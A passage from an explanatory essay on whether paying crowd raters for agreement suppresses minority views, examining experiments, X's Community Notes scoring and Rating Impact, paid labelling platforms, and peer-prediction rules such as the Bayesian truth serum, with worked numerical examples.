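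That gender gap runs in the opposite direction to the one from the game. Otterbacher was testing the theory that people describe those who match their expectations in more abstract terms. The gap fits that theory for firefighters, 3.5 per cent of whom were women in the United States, but not for bartenders, more than half of whom were women. In *How Do We Talk About Other People?* (2019), Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues also paid a flat fee, for ten tags on each of a set of portraits with identical clothes, poses and backgrounds. What workers chose to mention still often varied with the person's race and gender. The game's scoring may have made stereotyping worse, but measuring by how much would require the same images labelled for flat pay. The 2018 result does suggest that a hint about what other people wrote is enough to change a description, even when workers aren't paid to follow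 it.

### When agreement pay improved accuracy

The best evidence for agreement pay comes from *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011), which tested social and financial incentive schemes on workers doing a content-analysis task in an online labour market. Workers were more accurate when a scheme both asked them to think about how their peers would respond and offered a financial incentive. A bonus for agreement does much the same, because it gives workers a financial reason to think about one another's answers. Most of the other schemes had weak effects, and the results varied considerably with the difficulty of the task.

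Shaw and colleagues needed answers they could treat as correct to measure accuracy, which limits how far their result applies to the joke. When a question has a right answer that most careful people find, a worker who matches the others more often will usually also be right more often, whether she read the material more carefully or gave up her own mistaken answer for the one she expected others to give. On a subjective question, the requester wants her to read more carefully, but she ruins the data if she replaces her own answer with the one she expects others to give.

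Workers in India scored significantly lower than American workers under every treatment. When questions have correct answers, a requester can treat this gap as a difference in performance. If the same gap appeared in ratings of offensiveness, it might reflect a difference of opinion, but a bonus for matching a mostly American pool would penalise the Indian workers either way.

Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, tried agreement bonuses on a task much closer to the subjective kind. They asked 1,135 workers on Mechanical Turk which emotion the author of a tweet had felt while writing it, with 20 emotions to choose from as well as "no emotion" and "other". Each worker labelled ten tweets for 50 cents and could earn a ten-cent bonus. Only the description of the bonus varied. It went to answers that showed extra effort, were accurate according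 to experts, had the approval of professors, agreed with those of other workers, were "more surprisingly common" than workers collectively predicted, or both agreed with others and were novel. (The last two put into everyday words a relative of the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that pays for answers more common than people predict.)

The wording made no significant difference on 70 tweets that the researchers had chosen as easy, but it did on 70 difficult ones, many of them sarcastic or confusing. On the difficult tweets, workers agreed with one another most when they were told that their answers should both agree with others and be novel. Workers who read an appeal to extra effort agreed least, but those simply offered a bonus of ten cents, on top of 50 cents, for agreeing with other workers did not agree significantly more.

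Madjiheurem and colleagues also report that the "agree and novel" wording led to the most correct answers, although it was significantly better than only one of the other five, the appeal to effort. They determined which answers were correct from the workers' own labels, not an outside source. For each tweet, they pooled the labels from all six groups and accepted the most common one, along with any other label that at least half as many workers had chosen. Each tweet got about 80 labels. If 32 workers chose anger, 20 sadness and 12 disgust, the cutoff would be 16, so anger and sadness would count as correct and disgust would not.

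Allowing more than one right answer is kinder to minorities than a majority vote. It still means that if the 12 workers who saw disgust had been tempted into answering "anger", their correctness score would have gone up. Workers who read a sarcastic tweet twice and finally got the sarcasm would have raised it too. The experiment can't tell these apart, so it doesn't show whether minority readings survived the bonus. (The tweet's author did feel something in particular, so the question may even have a true answer, but nobody asked the authors.)

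### Paying for new answers or for votes

In these experiments, a rater's answer both expressed their view and decided their bonus. Lasecki, Homan and Bigham (2018), in *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses From the Crowd*, separated proposing an answer from voting for one. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk five vague images, one at a time, with the descriptions that earlier workers had proposed. A worker could propose a new description, vote for an existing one, or abstain for a guaranteed two cents. Proposing or voting for a description paid only if it went on to get the most votes. Workers could not see how many votes each description had.

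The researchers recruited 111 workers and varied what a winning proposal and a winning vote were worth. These are the results for the workers in their table, with averages worked out from its totals:

| Pay for a winning proposal | Pay for a winning vote | Workers | Proposals per image | Proposals as a share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 4 cents | 20 | 7.8 | 39% |
| 12 cents | 5 cents | 33 | 8.2 | 25% |
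| 8 cents | 8 cents | 20 | 2.6 | 13% |
| 5 cents | 12 cents | 10 | 2.6 | 27% |
| 4 cents | 20 cents | 18 | 2.6 | 14% |

Lasecki and colleagues write that the number of answers fell from an average of 7.8 to one as votes became more valuable, but 13 proposals over five images is an average of 2.6. They also describe the decline as linear, which the table doesn't really support. Nearly all of the drop comes when the pay for a vote reaches the pay for a proposal, and raising it further doesn't change the count. Differences in group size also complicate the comparison, because the first worker to see an image has nothing to vote for. That worker is a larger share of a group of ten, which may be why the share of proposals goes back up in the fourth row.

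Small sums still made a large difference overall. Raters gave about eight descriptions for each picture when finding a new one paid well, and fewer than three for the same pictures when it paid no better than endorsing someone else's. A requester who saw only the second set of answers might think the pictures were less ambiguous than they are.

Even the 20-cent proposals were rewarded by consensus, since a new description earned nothing unless it won. Lasecki and colleagues wonder whether someone who recognised a picture as the work of a particular photographer would mention it, or would suggest something simpler that other people could confirm. In one round, however, voters apparently rewarded a description for sounding knowledgeable. Shown a gate in front of a staircase at the Colosseum in Rome, they gave the most votes to a detailed description that placed the stairs below an ancient aqueduct,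 ahead of "gate", "Staircase" and a proposal that correctly called the place a Roman ruin.

Some workers may have voted repeatedly to create a majority for their own choice. They could vote more than once by pressing the back button in their browsers, and 375 decisions to vote produced 464 votes. When a winning vote was worth 20 cents, 76 decisions produced 124 votes. Lasecki and colleagues can't say how many of the extra votes were accidental, but they think there were too many for all of them to be. Basing pay on the majority vote gives workers a reason to influence it that flat pay does not.

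### When careful raters converge

Law and von Ahn, in *Human Computation*, make the usual case for agreement pay, which is that spammers are less likely to cheat if they earn nothing unless they match the majority. The model in *Learning to Incentivize* shows when that works. Suppose a question has a correct answer, which a rater finds 90 per cent of the time if she tries and 60 per cent of the time if she doesn't. If the other raters are trying, then trying raises her chance of matching one of them from 58 to 82 per cent. With a bonus of ten cents, that increase is worth 2.4 cents, so she will try on any item where the effort costs her less than that. In general, if the bonus is B, and raters have accuracy P when they try and p when they don't, effort is worth B(P − p)(2P − 1). She also has no reason to lie, because the others have probably found the same answer.

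With the same ten-cent bonus for the joke, a rater who answers "no" without reading it earns 7 cents on average, because she matches a random other rater 70 per cent of the time. The seven honest readers who say no also match 70 per cent of the time, but the three who say yes match only 30 per cent of the time, so honest readers match 58 per cent of the time on average and earn 5.8 cents. Skipping the joke therefore pays 1.2 cents more than reading it and answering honestly. This assumes the rater who skips it knows that most others will say no, as she might if most of the jokes in the task are harmless. If she doesn't know, the bonus does give her a reason to read, but she will read to work out what the others will think.

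Worse, all ten raters could answer "no" to everything and collect every bonus without reading anything. *Learning to Incentivize* acknowledges that its model can't rule this out. Von Ahn and Dabbish planned to swap in recorded partners if players agreed to type "a" for every picture. Raters could settle on "no" even without communicating, because it is usually the safe answer.

Paying for agreement is therefore a reasonable way to encourage effort when a task has a shared answer that is hard to find, such as whether a blurred photograph shows a dog or whether a sarcastic tweet is a complaint. It gives misleading results when careful raters would still disagree, and a single task can contain both kinds of item. A requester can get some idea of the mix by first giving a sample to conscientious raters at a flat rate, with plenty of time. If they agree, a bonus may help hurried raters reach the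 same answers. If they still split seven to three, a bonus for matching can raise agreement only by changing what some raters report or which raters stay.

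## Do raters with minority views conform on real platforms?

The experiments on agreement pay lasted minutes and put a few cents at stake. On a real platform, raters come back for months, learn which answers succeed, and can lose privileges if they keep giving answers that fail. The best-documented case is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), because X publishes the ratings and the scoring code.

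In X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to the public only if its ratings pass a test. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated) counts 1,408,000 people who had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. Their reward is permission to write notes and to have their ratings count.

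### How the scoring works

Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, with a form of majority rule. According to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, a note needed "helpful" ratings from at least 84 per cent of its raters. On 28 February 2022 the company switched to bridging, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. The software predicts each rating with this formula:

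r = μ + h + i + f·g

Here r is the rating, which is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The other terms are:

- μ, a baseline shared by all ratings
- h, the rater's generosity, which is high for someone who calls most notes helpful
- i, the note's general helpfulness, after allowing for who rated it
- f·g, the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint

Each viewpoint is a positive or negative number. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The software searches for the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics, so people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. It also penalises large numbers, and *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) gives the penalty on h and i as five times the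 penalty on f and g. The software therefore tends to explain ratings by viewpoint where it can, and attributes what is left to the note's general helpfulness.

A note with an i of at least 0.4 gets the status Helpful and appears under the post. A note with an i below about −0.05 gets the status Not Helpful. Notes in between keep the status Needs More Ratings.

The difference from majority rule appears when one camp is much larger than the other. Suppose 85 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 15 have a viewpoint of −1, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and the penalties are too small to matter.

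| | Note liked by one camp | Note liked by most of both |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the larger camp | 85 of 85 | 68 of 85 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the smaller camp | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Overall share | 85% | 80% |
| Under the old majority rule | Shown | Not shown |
| General helpfulness (i) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Under bridging | Not shown | Shown |

For the note on the left, the larger camp's average rating is 1 and the smaller camp's is 0. The formula fits both averages exactly with a g of 0.5 and an i of 0.3. Adding raters from the larger camp would raise the overall share but would not change i.

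### Rating Impact

In September 2022, Twitter introduced a score called Rating Impact. New contributors start at zero and must reach five before they can write notes. According to the company's rule, as quoted by Social Media Today, the score rises when someone rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later reaches, and falls when the rating is the opposite. Bertani and colleagues, citing X's guide for contributors, describe the five-point requirement as still in force. Contributors also lose the ability to write more notes if three of their last five have the status Not Helpful.

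X uses a related score to decide whose ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes it as the share of a person's early ratings that matched the note's final status, with an extra penalty for endorsing abusive notes. The software scores notes twice and excludes anyone below 0.66 from the second round. A rater who matched on 13 of 20 notes would score 0.65, so X would leave all her ratings out of the second round.

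These rewards are based on consensus, but contributors lose points for dissenting from an agreement between the camps rather than from the majority view. In the example above, the note that only the larger camp liked gets no status, so none of the 15 people who rejected it loses points. The other note becomes Helpful, and the 20 people who rejected it lose points, 17 of them from the larger camp. This is much better for an organised minority than a bonus for matching the majority, but it does not help someone who disagrees with both camps.

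Rating Impact also gives people a reason to be selective about which notes they rate. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 87 per cent of notes written since the start of 2024 had no final status, so ratings on them earned nothing. The quickest way to reach a Rating Impact of five is to rate notes on which the camps are likely to agree.

### What changed after September 2022

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs that raters had started to conform. They reran X's scoring software for every week from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the results before and after 1 October 2022, shortly after Rating Impact began. "Minority" here means the smaller of the two camps that the software infers from the ratings, whatever its size in the population.

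The minority camp shrank from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent of raters. Those who remained in it also moved towards the centre, from an average distance of 0.52 to 0.41, although the reported margins around those figures overlap heavily.

The researchers then followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change. Before the change, their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the product f·g, so they mostly liked notes from their own side. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.53. A fall that large would be very unlikely if ratings were randomly assigned to the two periods (p = 0.004).

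Minority raters also changed what they rated. Among 1,052 established contributors, of whom 354 belonged to the minority camp, the share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's (p = 0.028). Their total number of ratings rose by about 14 per cent relative to the others, which falls just short of statistical significance. The platform therefore lost some of their input on the subjects where their views differed most, and a count of active raters would not show this loss.

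Notes on controversial topics also fared worse. The share of posts whose first note ended up Helpful rose from 6.1 to 12.6 per cent on controversial topics, and from 6.2 to 19.9 per cent on other topics. The category is rough, because the researchers sorted topics by hand and counted the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial but climate change as uncontroversial. When they instead used notes with extreme viewpoint scores, the gap between the two groups widened even more.

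### Was Rating Impact the cause?

We would expect these patterns if minority raters were conforming. But nobody randomly assigned contributors to the new rule, and a lot else happened to Community Notes that autumn.

Twitter relaxed its criterion for a helpful note at around the same time, as Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge. That could widen the gap between topics without anyone rating differently, if more of the uncontroversial notes than of the controversial ones were just below the old threshold. Twitter also said, in the announcement that introduced Rating Impact, that it would admit larger groups of contributors and show notes to more people. Elon Musk took over the company in October, and the United States held midterm elections in November. Comparing minority raters with other raters over the same weeks controls for changes that affected everyone equally, but the two groups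 could have reacted differently to the takeover or the elections.

A more awkward problem is that, for most of the "after" period, the 1,202 people in the correlation test could write notes without earning five points. They were all existing contributors, and their ratings run from August to the end of December. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes a Community Notes statement that from September only new contributors had to earn the right to write. Community Notes extended the requirement to existing contributors in December. Existing contributors might still have cared about their scores, or expected the rule to reach them, but newcomers had the strongest reason to conform.

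Alimohammadi and colleagues found that between October and January, established raters moved 0.049 towards the majority on average, while newcomers barely moved. They take this as a sign that the people who lived through the change became more strategic. That may be right, since newcomers may have conformed from their first day and had nothing left to adjust. But the result would be the same if Rating Impact had no effect on newcomers.

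A rater's viewpoint score can also change when her ratings don't, because the software places raters relative to one another. If many new people join at one end, she can drift towards the middle. The size of the shift depends on the software too. Between the autumn and the following period, the minority share among established raters fell by 6.6 points with the 2022 version of the code, but by only 3.0 points when the researchers used a more stable starting procedure from the 2025 version.

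The correlation is partly circular, because the software infers raters' viewpoints from ratings and the researchers then compare those viewpoints with ratings. When there are few ratings, the fitted viewpoints can follow them too closely, which inflates the correlation. This inflation fades as ratings accumulate, which would lower the correlation. A shift towards less divisive notes would have the same effect, because raters' viewpoints predict little when most notes are neutral.

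This last explanation can't account for everything. Alimohammadi and colleagues also estimated how much a rating rises for each extra unit of agreement in viewpoint. That slope fell from 1.38 to 0.85, which should not happen merely because people choose milder notes. Raters in the sample do seem to have followed their own side less.

It is less clear whether raters followed the consensus more. The software's errors in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76 per cent after the change. If raters were shifting towards the same expected outcome, their ratings should have become easier to predict, unless their guesses about that outcome were very noisy. The arrival of many new raters and unfamiliar notes is a simpler explanation for the increase.

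Bertani and colleagues compared the months before bridging with the seven months after it, and found that the division of raters into two camps was already weakening from March 2022, half a year before Rating Impact. A measure of how neatly contributors split into opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649, and it also fell among people active in both periods. Contributors gave one another more negative ratings over the same time, so they were not becoming more agreeable. Bertani and colleagues suggest that people may have given easy "not helpful" ratings to raise their Rating Impact. But their data end in September 2022, the month Rating Impact arrived, so it can explain very little of the change.

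Alimohammadi and colleagues partly reply to this by testing for a sudden break. The two-camp pattern weakened abruptly at the start of October, more than the earlier trend predicted. However, the test uses only nine weeks on each side of the break, and the wider rollout happened at the same time.

The evidence makes some conformity likely but does not show how much of it Rating Impact caused. X's public data could support a sharper test, because in December established contributors with scores below five suddenly had something to lose, while those already above five did not. If only the first group's ratings moved towards the expected outcome, that would be much stronger evidence that Rating Impact caused conformity. Researchers could also check whether newcomers start to dissent more once they have passed five.

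### A model of conformity

Alimohammadi and colleagues also built a mathematical model of what a conforming rater does. The rater has a private opinion of a note and a guess about the outcome that the platform will reach. Straying from either is costly, and the cost grows with the square of the distance. The best report is then a weighted average:

report = ρ × private opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

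The weight ρ is 1 for someone who always answers honestly. Take a rater whose opinion of a note is 0.2 and who expects the outcome to be 0.8. With a ρ of 0.9 she reports 0.26. With a ρ of 0.5 she reports 0.5, which moves her rating from close to "not helpful" to "somewhat helpful".

They prove that if raters behave like this, the estimated helpfulness of at least some notes will be wrong however many ratings come in. More raters reduce random error but don't correct a bias that everyone shares. The software also classifies people with mild minority views as part of the majority, so the platform underestimates the number of dissenters. This would matter for any dataset that infers raters' viewpoints from their labels.

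The model predicts what effects conformity would have, but it can't show that raters conformed. It also assumes that people conform more on controversial notes. The opposite seems just as plausible under bridging, because a note that splits the camps usually gets no status, so a rater isn't penalized for rating it honestly.

### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose scoring raters on stability instead of agreement. The software first fits the usual formula and calculates each rating's residual, which is the actual rating minus the predicted one. It then calculates the variance of each rater's residuals and fits the formula again, weighting each rater by one divided by that variance.

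A rater with minority views who reliably rates as her viewpoint predicts has small residuals. If her residuals are typically 0.1 in size, her variance is 0.01 and her weight is 100. A rater whose residuals are typically 0.5 has a variance of 0.25 and a weight of 4. These weights don't depend on how often either rater matches a note's final status, so a consistent dissenter keeps her influence.

The researchers tested the method on about a year of ratings from 2023 and 2024, using each week's fit to predict the next week's ratings. The average error was 5.7 per cent smaller than with X's method, and the median error was 28 per cent smaller. The gap suggests that the method mostly improved predictions that were already fairly good and reduced large errors much less.

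Predicting ratings better also does not necessarily lead to choosing better notes. The method gives more weight to people who are easy to predict, including some who are predictable for bad reasons. If someone presses "helpful" on every note without reading, the generosity term h absorbs most of that habit, and what remains is no larger than the variation in the notes themselves. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance is 0.04 and the weight is 25. If the formula can only predict a 70 per cent chance that a careful rater will say "helpful", the variance is 0.21 and the weight is about 5, so the careless rater would count about five times as much. A rigid partisan would likewise outweigh somebody who sometimes sides with the other camp after checking the sources.

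The method protects dissent only if the formula can represent it. A rater with firm, stable opinions on a subject that divides both camps internally will look erratic, because those opinions can't be predicted from a single viewpoint number. The proof that stability weights are the most efficient also assumes honest ratings, and Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open whether raters would behave differently under the new rule.

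### What bridging leaves out

Bridging stops a large camp from outvoting a small one, but X publishes nothing when the camps disagree, so a small camp can't get its view published on its own either.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined the system outside the United States by comparing the software's viewpoint scores with independent data on political positions in 13 countries. They used all 1.9 million notes that had been rated by March 2025, which had 135 million ratings in total. The scores captured the main political divide across those countries, and the published notes had support from both sides. Because notes needed that support to be published, posts on divisive subjects were less likely to get one. Notes about recent elections in the United States, the United Kingdom, France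 and Germany were published less often than other notes.

This is a serious problem for fact-checking, because a false claim about an election may go uncorrected when one side won't accept the correction. Withholding a verdict is more defensible for subjective labels. If a religious community found the joke about its religion offensive and everyone else didn't, a majority vote would record "not offensive", while a bridging rule would record no verdict. Recording no verdict is closer to the truth, but a dataset made only of bridged verdicts would have no labels where people's values differ. X publishes the individual ratings, so researchers can still see any disagreement the raters expressed.

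Bridging can also connect only groups that the software can detect. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater two viewpoint numbers instead of one. The first tracked whether a rater leaned left or right. They interpret the second, which was largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second number improved predictions of ratings not used in the fitting, while adding a third improved them only slightly.

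Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, they found that X had published 71.5 per cent of those that were also neutral on the second dimension, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral. X's single number can't show that one group of raters found the latter notes helpful and another didn't, so the software treats them as having limited appeal. Some may really be less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos don't claim that X should publish them all. But the software classes a conservative and a liberal who both distrust health agencies as opponents, and counts their agreement as agreement across a divide.

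Small language communities have a simpler problem, which is a shortage of raters. X published 7.8 per cent of the notes written in Greek, compared with 10.9 per cent of notes worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings each note had received, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 per cent, so the gap came from too few ratings and not from the publication rule itself.

### Paid raters who guess what the client wants

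Dissenting can lose Community Notes contributors influence and paid raters their fee. The evidence on how paid raters respond comes mostly from interviews and requesters' reports.

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) interviewed crowdworkers who had labelled misogynistic tweets, at first without definitive instructions. One participant said that the lack of definitive instructions would normally make them uncomfortable and that they would message the requester for more guidelines, because earlier requesters had given too little guidance and then rejected the work. Another said, "it's whatever you want, you're paying for it". These remarks show people treating a question about their own judgement as a question about the client's, but neither shows that anyone changed an honest label.

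*A Crowdsourcing Procedure for the Discovery of Non-Obvious Attributes of Social Image* (2014) reports that workers asked for open-ended descriptions of fashion images often worried about rejection, because they were used to tasks with one right answer. The researchers responded with a "Reject List", initially empty and extended during the work, that showed workers what would not be accepted. No worker objected to it, but nobody compared descriptions written with and without the list, and the researchers had no evidence that it improved them. A list that reassures workers also shows them what the client thinks. The researchers also warned that rejecting answers can exclude some people's perceptions from the results.

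*The Consensus Trap* makes a much broader claim, that the threat of non-payment makes workers suppress their own judgement. Munir and colleagues reached it by sorting papers from seven conferences into themes, and they present it as part of an argument against the idea of a single true label. Such a review can show that a concern recurs in the literature, but not how often workers suppress an opinion or how many labels change as a result. The interviews and the fashion study support the part about fear of rejection. Establishing the rest would require giving comparable workers the same subjective items with and without a threat to their pay, and comparing the labels.

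### Platforms that pay only for the majority's answer

Some platforms tell workers to conform when an item is ambiguous. ASG, which pays workers in the cryptocurrency BSV, typically gives each item to three people and pays those whose label matches the majority. ASG's *Labeling Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* lists sentiment analysis and content moderation among its common tasks, and tells workers who face a truly ambiguous item to "choose the label that most people would reasonably pick". A worker who follows this instruction on a divisive item will therefore choose the label they expect most people to pick, even if they disagree with it.

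If the pool splits 70 to 30 on the joke, a worker who honestly answers "no" gets paid 91 per cent of the time, and a worker who honestly answers "yes" gets paid 51 per cent of the time. These workers risk the whole fee, whereas workers in the earlier experiments risked only a bonus. When the task allows it, ASG tells workers to skip items they are unsure about. A dissenter who skips an item avoids the loss, but her answer is not recorded.

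Sahara AI, a company that collects training data through a distributed network of contributors, used peer review in a similar way. *Decentralized Data Collection and Labeling at Scale* (Barragan, 2025) describes a month-long trial with more than 10,000 participants. On the research tasks, other contributors reviewed each submission and accepted or rejected it by majority vote, and only accepted submissions earned points. Some of the questions were matters of taste, such as the best outfit for a date or the ideal gift for a first date.

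Barragan reports that 92 per cent of the submissions that peers accepted also passed a check by the company's staff. That result is useful for a factual question, but for date outfits it means that the staff shared the reviewers' taste. It also doesn't cover the submissions that reviewers rejected. For its next round, the company introduced faster bans. Where a task requires 80 per cent accuracy, two errors in the first five answers lead to immediate disqualification. Barragan does not explain what would count as an error about a date outfit. If it means disagreeing with the reviewers, someone with unusual taste could be disqualified after five answers, before anyone could find out whether that taste was consistent.

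## Can a scoring rule reward agreement without penalising minority views?

A match bonus penalises dissenters because it pays for raw agreement, so the most common answer earns the most. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to reward honest answers without an answer key. These rules also score a rater's answer against other raters' answers, but most compare the agreement with a benchmark, such as how much agreement people expected. If 30 per cent of raters find a joke offensive and the benchmark is 15 per cent, answering "offensive" can earn more than answering "not offensive".

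### The Bayesian truth serum

The best-known rule comes from Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Each rater gives her own answer and also predicts what share of raters will give each answer. Her answer then scores

log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and the logarithm is natural. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than the raters collectively predicted. Prelec wrote that this "removes all bias in favor of consensus", even for people who believe they hold a minority view.

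Suppose 30 per cent of raters say yes to the joke. Those who say no predict that 15 per cent will say yes, and those who say yes predict 40 per cent. The scores are

yes: log(0.30 / (0.15^0.7 × 0.40^0.3)) = log(0.30 / 0.201) = +0.40

no: log(0.70 / (0.85^0.7 × 0.60^0.3)) = log(0.70 / 0.766) = −0.09

Raters also get a score for their predictions, which is the sum over the answers of actual share × log(predicted share / actual share). It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, so a rater does best by giving her real estimate. Here it is −0.02 for the yes-raters and −0.07 for the no-raters. If the two scores count equally, all the raters' scores sum to zero, and a requester has to convert them into bonuses.

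Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why honesty should pay. People treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A rater who finds the joke offensive thinks 40 per cent will agree, and she expects raters who aren't offended to predict fewer. She therefore expects the average prediction to be too low, which would give yes a positive score. If she were right about the 40 per cent, yes would score +0.59 and no would score −0.21. A rater who isn't offended reasons the same way, and if he were right that only 15 per cent will say yes, no would score +0.05 and yes would score −0.15. Both expect to earn more by answering honestly, although their estimates can't both be right.

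The proof assumes that raters start from a common prior, meaning the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided, and update it by Bayes' rule using their own opinion as evidence. It also assumes that the pool is large enough that no single rater noticeably changes the averages. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because a rater who expects everyone else to be honest maximises her expected score by being honest too.

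Weaver and Prelec are themselves sceptical that real surveys meet these conditions. People with the same opinion often make quite different predictions, and the game has other equilibria besides the honest one. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum to train language models, notes that honesty may not be the best strategy with only three respondents, and that scores have no limit if someone predicts 0 or 100 per cent. If one of our ten raters predicted that nobody would say yes, the geometric mean would be zero and every yes would earn an infinite score.

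### When everyone overestimates the minority

Now suppose the joke has caused a public row, and people think more raters are offended than really are.

| | Underestimated minority | Conspicuous minority |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who say yes | 30% | 30% |
| Share of yes that no-raters predict | 15% | 40% |
| Share of yes that yes-raters predict | 40% | 45% |
| Average prediction (geometric mean) | 20% | 41% |
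| Score for yes | +0.40 | −0.32 |
| Score for no | −0.09 | +0.18 |

In the second column, a rater who finds the joke offensive would score 0.50 more by saying it isn't. She doesn't know this at first, because she predicts that 45 per cent will say yes. If they did, yes would score +0.06 and no would score −0.05, so she answers honestly and gets the lower score.

A single loss might be bad luck, since the theorem concerns expected scores. But predictions of 40 and 45 per cent are consistent only if raters began by expecting about 42 per cent to say yes (0.42 × 45 + 0.58 × 40 ≈ 42). If only 30 per cent say yes across many jokes of this kind, the raters' shared prior is wrong. Once she learns this from her scores, she expects 30 per cent to say yes while the others still predict 40 or more. She no longer shares their prior, so the theorem no longer applies to her, and she can expect a higher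 score by lying.

The common prior is therefore the assumption that fails. If raters share a mistaken prior, honest dissenters lose money without expecting to. Raters who correct the mistake have a reason to conform.

### Paying more for a rarer match

The serum also asks for a lot of extra work, because raters have to predict a whole distribution for every item. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, tested a simpler rule called the peer truth serum. A rater earns a bonus if her answer matches that of one random rater, and the bonus is a constant divided by how common that answer has been so far. If the constant is 3 cents and 15 per cent of earlier answers were yes, her expected earnings on the joke are

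yes: 30% × (3 / 0.15) = 6.0 cents

no: 70% × (3 / 0.85) = 2.5 cents

If 40 per cent of earlier answers were yes, the same calculation gives 2.3 cents for yes and 3.5 cents for no. As with the original serum, her minority answer earns more than the majority answer only if it is more common than the benchmark.

The proof assumes that a rater's prior matches the published distribution, and that forming an opinion raises her estimate of how common that answer is by a larger factor than it raises her estimate for any other answer. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) says the second condition holds when raters believe they are observing the same thing, such as the number of customers in a restaurant at a given time. Two people reading a joke about the religion of one of them aren't observing the same thing in that sense.

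Faltings and colleagues tested the rule on Mechanical Turk by asking workers to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. The photograph contained 34 of these devices. Some workers first read that earlier data showed an average of 60 devices per image. The researchers measured how far the workers' average count was from the true number.

| Payment | Error with no hint | Error after the hint of 60 |
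|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Bonus for matching another worker | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Peer truth serum | not tested | 0.8 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 |

The peer truth serum did significantly better than flat pay after the misleading hint (p = 0.009), and its advantage over the simple match bonus fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). But its instructions may have revealed that the hint was misleading. Workers read that a match near the current average would earn one cent and a match anywhere else would earn six, which suggests rather strongly that 60 is wrong. The error measure can also understate workers' errors, because counts that are too high cancel out counts that are too low.

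More importantly, the requester knew the hint was false. With the joke, a requester who sees few yes answers in earlier data can't tell whether they reflect a bias that needs correcting or what people really think.

The Bayesian truth serum did badly even without a hint, probably because it confused people. Faltings and colleagues used a simplified version with wording from Shaw and colleagues' study, and 28.5 per cent of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9 per cent under the other schemes.

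### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Several rules replace predictions with a benchmark from other items in the batch. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, pay a rater for matching another rater on an item, then subtract the rate at which the two would match by chance, much as Cohen's kappa does. They estimate chance agreement from answers the two gave to different items. Over a whole batch, each answer is worth on average the share of raters who give it on this item minus the share who give it on other items. If 15 per cent of answers to the other jokes are yes, this comes to

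yes: 30 − 15 = +15 points

no: 70 − 85 = −15 points

If 40 per cent of those answers are yes, yes is worth −10 points and no is worth +10.

Under this rule, raters would earn nothing by all saying no to everything, because their actual agreement and the agreement expected by chance would both be 100 per cent. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays better. Their proof assumes a hidden true answer that each rater finds at least half the time. They point out that honesty is harder to encourage where there may be no such answer, because an honest rater may then be in the minority.

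This rule can also give careful raters who consistently disagree the same score as raters who pick one button and never read anything. If the same three people always say yes to the thousand jokes and the same seven always say no, a yes earns 30 − 30 = 0 points and a no earns 70 − 70 = 0, whether or not anyone read the jokes.

The original rule works only for questions with two answers. *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) handles any number of answers by dividing the match bonus by how common the answer is across the batch, and it allows raters to have different prior beliefs. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) uses correlated agreement, which counts two answers as a match if they occur together on the same item more often than on different items. Different answers can therefore match, which is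 useful when raters disagree systematically.

### Raters who see the same item differently

Suppose half the jokes in a batch are about religion and half are about the army. Seventy per cent of raters object only to the army jokes, and 30 per cent object only to the religious ones. "Offensive" and "not offensive" each make up half of all answers, so chance agreement is 50 per cent. A rater from the smaller group who answers honestly matches a random rater 30 per cent of the time and earns 30 − 50 = −20 points per joke. If she copies the larger group, she earns 70 − 50 = +20. Sap and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern between conservative and liberal raters.

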